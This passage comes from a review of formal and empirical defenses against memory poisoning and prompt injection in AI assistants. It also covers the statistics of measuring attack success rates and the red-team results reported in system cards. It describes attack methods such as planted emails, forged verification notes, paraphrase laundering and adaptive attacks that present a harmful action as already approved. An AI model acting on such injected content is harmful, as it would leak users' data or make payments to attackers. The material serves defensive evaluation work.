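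| Outside content | Nothing that has outside effects |

The software also treats anything the agent derives from outside content as untrusted, which stops attackers from laundering that content through summaries and tools. Before a consequential action, the software checks the security-relevant detail, such as the account that will receive a payment. If that account came from an untrusted memory, the payment needs either two independent trusted sources or Maria's approval. Her approval works once, for one tool, account and amount, and it lapses if any of these changes. The assistant can therefore still read an email and answer it, which the two-label policy forbids.

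Louck ran 4,032 attack trials on eight models. Without a defense, 31.2% of the attacks succeeded, and with TMA-NM none did. The agents completed 95.9% of their legitimate tasks either way. On Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without the defense and in none of 96 with it.

Removing one part of the defense at a time shows what each contributes. Without the origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defense. When the option to confirm a value was removed instead, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%.

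The utility figures don't count the effort users spend confirming actions. In a separate test, every legitimate action that relied on outside information and lacked two confirming sources had to wait for the user's confirmation. How often this would happen to someone like Maria is unknown, but few people have two independent sources for a caterer's email address.

### What the computer checked

Louck wrote the design as a formal model and ran a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirming sources. Untrusted content did not cause a consequential action without confirmation or approval in any of the 3,270 reachable states. When Louck switched off the origin labels, the checker found a violation.

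The checker also found a violation for rules that judge a memory by its content or by its recorded link to a source. In this violation, the attacker writes untrusted text, and the agent paraphrases it and then acts on the paraphrase. Like Louck's benchmark, this result assumes that paraphrasing can break the recorded link, which MemLineage is designed to keep.

A check of 3,270 states doesn't directly establish anything about an assistant with thousands of memories, so Louck also used an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no step can make false, so it stays true after any number of steps. The checker confirmed that no step makes the property false from any state of the small model that satisfies it, including states the system would never reach. Louck then argued by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference. The argument is short and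 seems sound, but no computer has checked it, and Louck doesn't claim a fully mechanized proof.

All of this depends on the assumption that the software always records the true origin. The attacker can write anything in an email but can't make it arrive through the channel for Maria's own messages. Several risks remain even if the labels are right when the agent saves a memory:

- **Compromised trusted tools.** Louck simulated attackers who had taken over trusted sources. One such source wasn't enough to get a false value approved. With two independent ones, 67% of the attacks succeeded, and requiring a third confirmation brought this back to zero.
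- **Biased answers.** The assistant may still tell Maria that the meeting is on Friday. Louck's software shows where the claim came from but doesn't block it.
- **Careless approvals.** If a convincing email leads Maria to approve a payment to the wrong account, the proof counts that payment as authorized.
- **Values the software can't trace.** It has to work out which memory an account number came from. In the 4,032 trials it did this by comparing text, and Louck concedes that an attacker could disguise a value to avoid a match.

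### Hiding untrusted text from the agent

Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT goes further and doesn't let the main agent read untrusted memory. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted store, and the main agent receives only a numbered reference to the text. To read that text or pass it to a tool, the main agent needs approval at a gate that displays the exact text, its source and the user's request. Only text the user has typed or approved counts as trusted, and the output of every tool starts out untrusted.

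Jiang and colleagues prove two properties. Action Integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one the user typed or approved, word for word, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity means that untrusted content can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. More precisely, if two runs have the same typed input and random choices but different untrusted content, the agent behaves identically in both as long as the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions.

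This second property gives some protection against biased answers, which Louck's design does not cover. The agent can't absorb a false statement unless somebody approves it, but the property gives no protection after that approval.

The computer-checked part is also stronger than Louck's. Jiang and colleagues wrote their proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their result covers sessions of any length for a single user. It assumes correct labels, a display that shows the text faithfully and, for Action Integrity, approvals that reflect what the user wants. PerMIT can also share approved memories among many users, but the proofs for sharing were not checked by computer, and those results depend on how often reviewers catch poison.

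PerMIT's approvals are looser than Louck's. Once Maria approves an account number for the payment tool, the agent may reuse that number with the tool for a different purpose and amount. It may also combine two values that she approved separately and never saw together.

In tests with 120 harmless checks, the agents triggered the gate about once per check, asking for between 98 and 125 approvals. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who face many such requests get tired and stop reading them, and that attackers can target the person who approves. Jiang and colleagues let language models make the decisions instead. On the four models in their main test, these automatic reviewers wrongly rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests. The harmonic mean of utility ranged from 50% to 90%, compared with 86% to 96% when every decision was correct.

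No attack succeeded with the automatic reviewers in place. But when the gate accepted everything, attacks still failed every time on two of the four models and succeeded only 10% of the time on the other two. The results on the first two models therefore provide no evidence of whether the reviewers can catch poison. Jiang and colleagues leave an adaptive search against working reviewers to future research.

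### Checking the whole plan in advance

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, have the agent write a complete plan before it uses any tool. The planning model sees the user's request and short descriptions of stored results, but never the results themselves. A checker then traces two labels through the plan, one for how secret each value is and one for how trustworthy. A value computed from several others is as secret as the most secret of them and only as trustworthy as the least. The checker lets a value v flow to a destination d only if

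secrecy(v) ≤ secrecy(d) and trust(v) ≥ trust(d)

For a tool, secrecy(d) is the highest secrecy level of data it may receive, and trust(d) is the minimum trust it requires. The checker applies the same rule to decisions. If the plan says "if the email mentions an invoice, pay it", the payment inherits the email's low trust, even if the account number comes from Maria. Stored results keep their labels, so an account number stored as untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.

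| Design | Effect of untrusted memory | How an action can go ahead anyway | What supports the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-label policy (Das and colleagues) | No outgoing mail for the rest of the session | The user steps in | A proof by hand |
| TMA-NM (Louck) | It can't supply the details of a consequential action | Two independent trusted sources, or approval of that one action | A computer check of a small model, extended by hand |
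| PerMIT (Jiang and colleagues) | The agent can't read it or pass it to a tool | Approval of the exact text, reusable for that tool | A computer-checked proof for one user |
| SPA (Girrens and Wang) | The planner can't read it, and it can't flow into actions that require more trust | No way to approve an exception | Explicit rules, without a theorem |

SPA assumes that whoever installs the agent has set the right labels and limits for each tool. A trusted tool that returns attacker-controlled data under too high a label would defeat SPA, much as it would defeat Louck's design. A similar setting controls what the user may see, so SPA can withhold untrusted text from an answer, but it can't verify that the text it shows is true. SPA doesn't rely on approvals, so careless ones aren't a problem.

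The label check rejects a lot of useful work. On AgentDojo, turning it on lowered utility from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The typical rejected plan took something from an untrusted source, such as an amount from an invoice, and used it in an action, which people often want an assistant to do.

ASR fell only slightly, from 0.4% to 0.0% on the original benchmark and from 0.3% to 0.2% on the longer version, because fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of these attacks. (Two of the successful attacks behind that 0.2% were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan but the benchmark still counted a success.) Girrens and Wang concede that their attack is a weak test of delayed poisoning. Even when they showed stored values to the planner, which should have made such poisoning easier, ASR rose only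 to 0.6%. The experiment therefore measures the label check's drawbacks quite well but hardly measures its security benefit.

### Have designers tested these defenses only on static attacks?

Several earlier systems also enforce security outside the model, mostly within a single session. CaMeL has one model turn the user's request into a program, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. Ordinary code runs the program and checks where each value came from and who may receive it. Fides labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, then checks the labels before each tool call. Progent uses rules to limit which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Ordinary code enforces the rules, but a language model writes them and may update them during the task.

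Nobody has run the same independent, adaptive test on all of these systems. Narisetty and colleagues go further in their abstract than the rest of their paper supports, warning that designers have validated every one of these systems only on static benchmarks, the same method that made twelve defenses look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Their paper reports that Progent's designers attacked the model that updates its rules and found attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. It also reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, through which information can leak without passing a check. Narisetty and colleagues mention no adaptive test of Fides, but Jiang and colleagues credit it with a formal proof, so its security doesn't rest on benchmarks alone.

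Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three AgentDojo applications. In their adaptive attack, they presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step, hoping the rule-writing model would allow it.

| Application | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
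| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, but it lowered average utility under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defense.

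A later benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), found instead that adding Progent raised the ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%, while a control modeled on CaMeL made little difference. A defense that only takes permissions away shouldn't help the attacker, so this version of Progent probably changed the agent's behavior in some other way. *INFUSE* limits the finding to its own adaptations of the two systems, but the increase is still a reason not to assume that Progent's published results carry over to a new setting.

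### When the better-informed attack does worse

In two of these studies, the better-informed attack succeeded less often, a warning sign familiar from image defenses. The adaptive attack on Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the softer wording meant to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They accept that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

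Louck's results show the problem more clearly, because it appears even without a defense:

| Defense | Blatant attack | Disguised attack | Attack that knows Louck's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 27.6% | 22.2% |
| Lineage | 24.4% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| TMA-NM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The informed attack adds forged confirmations to the planted text, such as a note that the finance department has verified it. With no defense in place, agents took the attacker's action in 22.2% of trials, down from 43.8% without these additions. There was no defense to overcome, so the added text itself must somehow have made the agents less willing to act. In nearly four-fifths of the informed-attack trials, then, the agent would not have taken the attacker's action even without a defense, and only the rest tested the defense.

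Someone who looked only at the most informed attacker in the second row would conclude that lineage is perfectly secure, although a cruder attack beat it 24% of the time. Testers should count every attack that succeeds. They should also search for an informed attack that works at least as well as the crude one on an undefended agent, before drawing conclusions from its failure against a defended one.

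None of this refutes Louck's proof. The proof covers every text an attacker could plant, including far better ones than Louck tried, and it doesn't depend on the trials, so the zeros in the last row add little to it. The software refuses any value it has traced to an unconfirmed untrusted source, so more trials with the same labels and the same tracing will keep producing zeros. Progent has no comparable proof that its model writes the right rules. The evidence for Progent comes mainly from tests, so a weak attack in those tests is a much bigger problem than one in Louck's.

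For a defense with a proof, testers learn more by attacking its assumptions. Narisetty and colleagues propose trying to forge origin labels, persuade users to approve actions, and leak data through side channels. They also propose recording how often the defense asks for approval, and they name an attack on Progent, which they haven't yet tried, that reaches its goal using only actions the rules already allow. Jiang and colleagues found the missing update in the two-label policy by tracing successful attacks through the code.

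## What does a measured attack success rate show?

A measured attack success rate (ASR) shows how often particular attacks succeeded on particular test cases, for a given number of attempts and a given rule for counting success. Researchers can use it to estimate how often the same attacks would succeed on similar cases, but not how often a different attack would. This limit matters most for defenses without a proof, because an ASR is usually the main evidence for them.

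### What the number depends on

A measured attack success rate can depend heavily on which attacks and cases are tested. Louck's version of lineage stopped every attack from the best-informed attacker but let through 24% of the crudest attacks. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested planted memories, agents retrieved nearly all of them for related requests but fewer than one in five for unrelated requests.

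Researchers also count success differently, even on the same benchmark. Das and colleagues count a theft only if the attacker receives all the personal information in the user's message. Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of attack but send up to two test requests per case, and count a success if either produces a recorded tool call containing the attacker's address. An email that reached the attacker without the user's data would count under this rule but not under Das and colleagues' original one.

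The denominator of the attack success rate can also vary. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil et al.) divides by the number of queries the agent ran, excluding those it skipped. If an agent skips 10 of 20 queries and gives the attacker's answer to 5 of the others, the rate is 50% under this rule, but 25% if skipped queries count as failed attacks.

The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two jailbreaks on the small model Vicuna-7B. One wraps a harmful request in a fictional scene, and the other keeps rewriting the request.

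| Attack | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional scene | 32% (one response) | 66% (five responses) |
| Rewriting | 64% (up to 25 responses) | 16% (up to five responses) |

The revised test also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the number of responses.

### When are two rates comparable?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together make a comparison of two attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each test accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to measure. The paper compares a violation of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one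 treatment and three-year survival for another, a mismatch that no sample size would fix.

One of their examples is an earlier paper that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG, a standard gradient attack. The jailbreak tried 49 settings for how the model samples its words and drew eight responses under each, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses to each request. GCG got one response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed about 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which attack is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using different versions of the attack text from its search.

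Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with the earlier paper's requests and sampling settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 responses rose under more random settings. Much of the jailbreak's apparent strength therefore came from drawing many responses.

They also sent 160 requests from another study to a Llama 2 model, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge. An attack that gets 50 attempts should therefore be compared with sending the plain request 50 times.

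The published success rates for AgentPoison, MINJA and Trojan Hippo don't meet the first condition because they measure different events. But not every test needs to produce a comparable number. A single email that makes Maria's assistant leak her data is enough to show that the assistant is vulnerable, regardless of the attack's overall success rate.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It may be a person, a list of phrases or a language model. If an attack's true success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be

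measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and researchers need to check both kinds of error separately for each system and attack.

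Real differences can be far larger. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. Its ASR was 96.0% when they counted every response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker. They didn't validate the language-model judge against human labels, so the 2.7% may also be inaccurate.

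Mistakes accumulate when an attack gets many attempts. Suppose a judge miscounts 1% of failures and its errors are independent. As Nguyen and colleagues calculate, an attack that never works would still appear to succeed in about 39.5% of cases after 50 attempts each:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared automated judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to jailbreaks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that drew up to 10,000 responses per request had the highest attack success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest after.

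However, people labeled only responses that an earlier automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are probably easy to judge, so the judges would likely be more accurate on the full set of responses. The correction also can't account for successes that the earlier judge missed.

A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. When they turned off the randomness in the judge's wording, ten verdicts gave the same rate as one. Turning off the randomness makes a test easier to repeat, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time.

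Tests of memory defenses can often avoid these problems. A tester can check the log of outgoing mail to see whether Maria's assistant emailed her data to a stranger. Determining whether a planted memory biased the assistant's advice is harder and usually requires a judge.

### What zero successes show

If a defense stops every attack in a 20-case test, the true attack success rate could still be well above zero. If the true rate were 5%, all 20 attacks would fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

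The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For N independent cases and a measured rate p, its limits are

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. When there are no successes, p is 0, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to

z² / (N + z²)

For 20 cases, this is 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16%.

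| Result | Upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 43% |
| 0 of 20 | 16% |
| 0 of 50 | 7% |
| 0 of 192 | 2% |
| 0 of 381 | 1% |

*ZoneClaw* (2026), which tests defenses for agents that operate a computer, uses the Wilson interval instead of the simpler and more familiar normal approximation, because the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width when all 15 trials of a setting have the same outcome. A zero-width interval would suggest that 15 failed attacks prove perfect security.

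Small tests also make it hard to compare good defenses. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) uses 50 questions from each of five datasets to test a defense for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It finds no successful attacks on two datasets, but its confidence intervals for individual datasets are 7 to 16 percentage points wide. It recommends at least 200 questions per dataset for finer comparisons.

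The interval accounts for chance in which cases ended up in the test, but not for attacks that nobody tried. Das and colleagues measured a 0% success rate on GPT-5 with Mem0, using emails optimized for GPT-5-mini. The upper limit of 16% applies only to those same emails on similar users. Testing them on 10,000 users would lower the limit but still wouldn't show how often emails optimized for GPT-5 itself would succeed.

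### When repeated runs are not new cases

The Wilson interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Das and colleagues calculated each rate from 20 cases, using five attack emails that were each tested on four users. If an email always worked on all four users or on none, there would be only five independent results, and the upper limit for zero successes would be 43%. The right limit is probably between 16% and 43%.

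Repeating the same scenarios many times can make a measured success rate look more precise than it is. *SMSR* (2026) tests a defense against memory poisoning and reports that one kind of attack succeeded in 37.8% of 450 trials, which were 15 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If all 450 trials were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 42%. If the repetitions added no information beyond the 15 scenarios, it would run from about 18% to 62%. More repetitions improve the estimate for those 15 scenarios but provide little information about others.

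One solution is to resample whole cases. *MemForm* draws a set of cases at random from the original ones 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ASR each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. This method keeps all the results from one case together, but it needs enough different cases to work. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that resampling a single group of related results gives an interval of zero width, which doesn't mean the ASR is certain.

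Results can also shift between batches of runs. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how many legitimate tasks an agent still completed after an attacker had poisoned its security rules. The same model completed 36% in one batch and 52% in another, with overlapping intervals of 24–50% and 38–65%. Comparing a defense from the second batch with the undefended agent from the first could credit the defense with a 16-point gain it did not cause. The study avoids this by comparing each defense only with an undefended run from the same batch.

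### Success within k attempts

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.2% and k = 15, this is about 3%. But an average of 0.2% per attempt can come about in very different ways:

| What produces the 0.2% average | Success within 15 attempts | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt has a 0.2% chance, in every case | 3.0% | 86% |
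| Attempts have a 10% chance in 2% of cases and none in the rest | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Attempts always succeed in 0.2% of cases and never in the rest | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A test with one attempt per case couldn't distinguish these three situations. In the second row, further attempts help the attacker only in the few vulnerable cases, and most of those attacks have already succeeded by the fifteenth attempt. In the third, every attempt on a case has the same outcome, so repeating it doesn't help. For the same average success rate per attempt, differences in difficulty between cases always make the result lower than the simple formula gives.

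An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can raise the chance of success, as happened in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. The chance then changes from one attempt to the next, so the formula, which assumes it stays constant, doesn't apply.

Researchers also need to say how they average over cases. *Cortex* distinguishes the share of all attempts that succeed from the average of the success rates for each case. Suppose an attacker succeeds in all 10 attempts on an easy case and in none of 90 on a hard one. The first measure gives 10% and the second 50%. The difference matters in practice because testers often stop working on a case once an attack succeeds, which leaves more attempts on the hard cases.

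### Predicting the effect of many attempts

Running thousands of attempts on every case is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a way to predict the result from a smaller test. Their method, SABER, assumes that each case has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It estimates the shape of the curve from n attempts per case, then predicts the success rate within a larger number N:

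ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The parameter α comes from the estimated curve and determines how quickly the share of cases without a successful attack shrinks as attempts increase. Suppose attacks succeed in 60% of cases within 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three jailbreaks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a largest error of about 6. A simpler method treats each request's observed success rate as exact, so it assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will always fail. Its average error was 12.04 points.

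The same approach can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate, a measure that Feng and colleagues call Budget@τ, where τ is the target rate. In the example above, reaching 90% would take about 10,000 attempts. They tested the measure with a target of 95%, using 200 attempts per request:

| Attack and model | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to letters, Llama 3.1 8B | 466 | 484 |
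| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 382 | 320 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

These predictions are useful, but the 19% error in the second row means the attacker would reach the target earlier than predicted. SABER's predictions of success rates also tend to underestimate the risk.

The method assumes that attempts on the same case are independent, which rules out attackers who learn from earlier attempts. It also assumes that the Beta distribution fits, and the distribution passed a statistical test in 9 of 12 settings. The basic formula further assumes that an attack will eventually succeed on every case. If a defense makes some attacks impossible, the success rate levels off below 100%, and Feng and colleagues give an extended formula for this situation. In their data, the judge decides which attacks succeeded, so false positives can build up in both the predicted and the actual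 rates.

Applying SABER to agent memory would need care because attempts may not be independent. If a stranger sends Maria's assistant 100 emails, each may leave something in the memory store that affects how the assistant handles the next. Testers could avoid this by restoring a fresh copy of the assistant before every attempt, but they would then be measuring a different attack from the one Maria faces.

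### Why an adaptive search is one trial

An adaptive search uses the result of each attempt to design the next, so its attempts are not independent. *Cortex* therefore counts the whole search as one trial with a fixed budget. Suppose testers run one search of 320 attempts and find no successful attack. Counted as one failed trial, the search gives a Wilson upper limit of 79% on the success rate. Counting the attempts as 320 independent trials would lower that limit to about 1%, even though the search may have spent all of them improving one bad idea.

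To learn more, testers need to repeat the search from different starting points and on different cases, with the same limit on attempts each time. They can then report, for example, that 3 of 40 searches succeeded within 320 attempts. This result applies to an attacker limited to 320 attempts and provides little information about one who can make 3,200.

Plotting the attack success rate against the number of attempts gives more information than reporting it at a single budget. Suppose attacks succeed in 10% of cases within 100 attempts against each of two defenses. If all the successes against the first defense came within five attempts, while those against the second came steadily and were still coming at the end, the second is likely to do much worse than the first at 1,000 attempts.

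The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. In Feng and colleagues' tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to letters succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but overtook it by the fifteenth. If real attackers can try 15 times, evaluators who test only one attempt would misjudge which of these attacks is the greater threat.

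Testers can often draw such a curve without extra attempts by recording when each search first succeeds. They also need to state what one unit of budget includes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks can get the same number of responses from the target but use very different amounts of computation, because one may also use other models to write and score its attempts.

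## What should a report of the remaining risk contain?

A report of the remaining risk, usually called residual risk, should state which attacks still succeed with the defense in place, how much effort they take, how much harm they could do, and which conditions nobody has tested. Residual risk includes whatever the tests did not cover, so an attack success rate (ASR) measures only part of it.

Much of the public evidence about products in everyday use comes from system cards, the documents in which AI developers report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards are a useful example because the company tested one model twice within six weeks and published very different figures.

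### What the system cards report

Anthropic breaks its prompt injection results down by surface (the kind of environment the agent works in), number of attempts and safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

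The last two figures match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios, the number used in Anthropic's later tests of this kind. If the February test was the same size, attacks succeeded in three fewer scenarios with the safeguards. The 95% intervals for the two rates would be 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%, so the benefit at 200 attempts is quite uncertain.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. These figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan and several partners, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that people had written for a public competition. The attack set was static for Opus 5, and Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

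The September results support that warning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports rates of 0.4% and 4.8% for Opus 5 on the same benchmark, which had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The rate within 15 attempts for another model, Claude Fable 5, rose by a similar factor, from the 2.8% that The Decoder reported in July to 6.5%.

The increase probably came from new attacks and scenarios that were harder to resist. The September test also included fallbacks, in which a safety classifier passes a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but these probably don't explain the increase. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered (1.13%) than when Fable 5 did (1.43%).

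Changing the attacker made a much larger difference. Anthropic also tests its models with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons before it acts. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions.

| Test | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, probes | Scenarios broken, probes |
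|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, same attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The increase between the first two rows probably comes from the fallbacks, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in the second test. For the third row, Gray Swan trained the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. In that test, the probes stopped four-fifths of the attempts that would have succeeded, yet the attacker still broke every scenario within 200 attempts. The probes would therefore help a lot if an attacker gets only one or two tries, but hardly at all if the attacker can keep trying.

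Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model. The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers usually don't know the target deployment and risk detection with every attempt. These differences are a good reason not to treat 90.93% as the risk to an ordinary user. This argument is more convincing for a company's private agent than for a product like Maria's assistant, which an attacker can practice on. Anthropic also notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes.

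### Which system did the test measure?

A success rate listed for one model may come from attacks on another. In the September test with the stronger attacker and without probes, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. All the successes came through the fallback to Opus 4.8, an older model. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% against it. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded.

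These results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The classifier diverted requests that looked like cyberattacks before they reached the model, and those may well have included the most dangerous injections. The combined figure is the relevant one for a user because the product includes the fallback.

A report should also state which safeguards were active during the test. Anthropic reported in July that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios. The Decoder suggested, based on the result with safeguards, that the model might have solved browser-based prompt injection.

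The attacks in the September version of the browser test came from testing an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't describe any search for attacks on auto mode itself. The result of 0 in 110 scenarios is therefore encouraging about those attacks, but weak evidence of how auto mode would fare against an attacker who studies it.

The settings listed in a report can be wrong. Gray Swan found that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used thinking, because a default had changed. In the graphical test, the published ASR for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% in September, while the ASR with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18%. The addition of fallbacks makes the comparison imperfect, but the corrected setting is the most likely reason for the ninefold increase without thinking.

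### The missing memory test

Neither of these cards lists a separate test of memory poisoning, nor does Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5. But memory and context poisoning has its own entry in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), the security nonprofit OWASP's list of the main risks for AI agents.

A low rate of prompt injection is still encouraging, since injection is the usual way to plant a memory. But the Gray Swan benchmark measures irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data or deleting files. If a stranger's email only got Maria's assistant to save a false note, that would probably not count as a successful attack. An email that gives the wrong day for a meeting contains no instruction, so a test of whether the model obeys injected instructions doesn't cover it.

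### From success to harm

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. An attack success rate (ASR) measures the chance that an attack succeeds once someone attempts it, so it leaves out how likely an attempt is. It also counts every success equally, however serious the consequences.

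For memory poisoning, a rough estimate needs at least four quantities:

expected harmful sessions = E × s × L × u

E is the number of malicious items the agent reads, s is the share it stores, L is the number of later sessions before someone removes a stored item, and u is the share of those sessions in which the item causes harm.

Suppose 100 malicious emails reach each of two assistants, and a poisoned memory causes harm in 5% of later sessions. The first assistant stores 2% of the emails, but nobody notices for 200 sessions. The second stores 10%, but a regular check removes them after 10 sessions.

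| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memories stored | 2 | 10 |
| Sessions before removal | 200 | 10 |
| Expected harmful sessions | 20 | 5 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how one assistant can have five times the storage rate of another and a quarter as many harmful sessions. A report that gave only the storage rate would wrongly rank the first assistant as less safe.

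The formula suits harm that builds up, such as biased recommendations, but works badly for theft. Once a stranger has Maria's tax details, stealing them again adds little harm, so the risk depends mainly on whether the first theft happens before anyone finds the poisoned memory. Reports should therefore separate kinds of harm instead of averaging over them. Anthropic does some of this by reporting that its staff checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all of them occurred in low-severity scenarios.

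Exposure, the E in the formula, depends more on the user than on the defense. An assistant that reads mail from anyone will process more malicious text than one that reads only a company's internal documents. A researcher usually can't know E, but can report the result per malicious item and let whoever deploys the agent supply E.

Persistence is easier to measure. Das et al. and Yang et al. did so by running ordinary sessions after planting the malicious memory. A report should give results at several delays and state how full the memory was, since both can change the outcome.

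### Can anyone find and remove the poison?

To recover, Maria first has to find the bad entry, which is hard if she can't read the memory store. Even if she can read it, a false statement may look true to her.

Deleting a poisoned entry may not be enough, because the assistant may already have used it in a summary or a reusable procedure. Finding and removing that derived material requires a record of which entries it came from, such as the links that MemLineage keeps. Without those links, the operator may have to either leave some poison in place or restore an older copy of the whole memory, which also discards everything legitimate saved since.

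The source can also poison a cleaned memory again, as it did for some of Leong's agents. Cleaning the memory of Maria's assistant would do little good if the stranger's email stayed in her inbox and the assistant read it again the next day.

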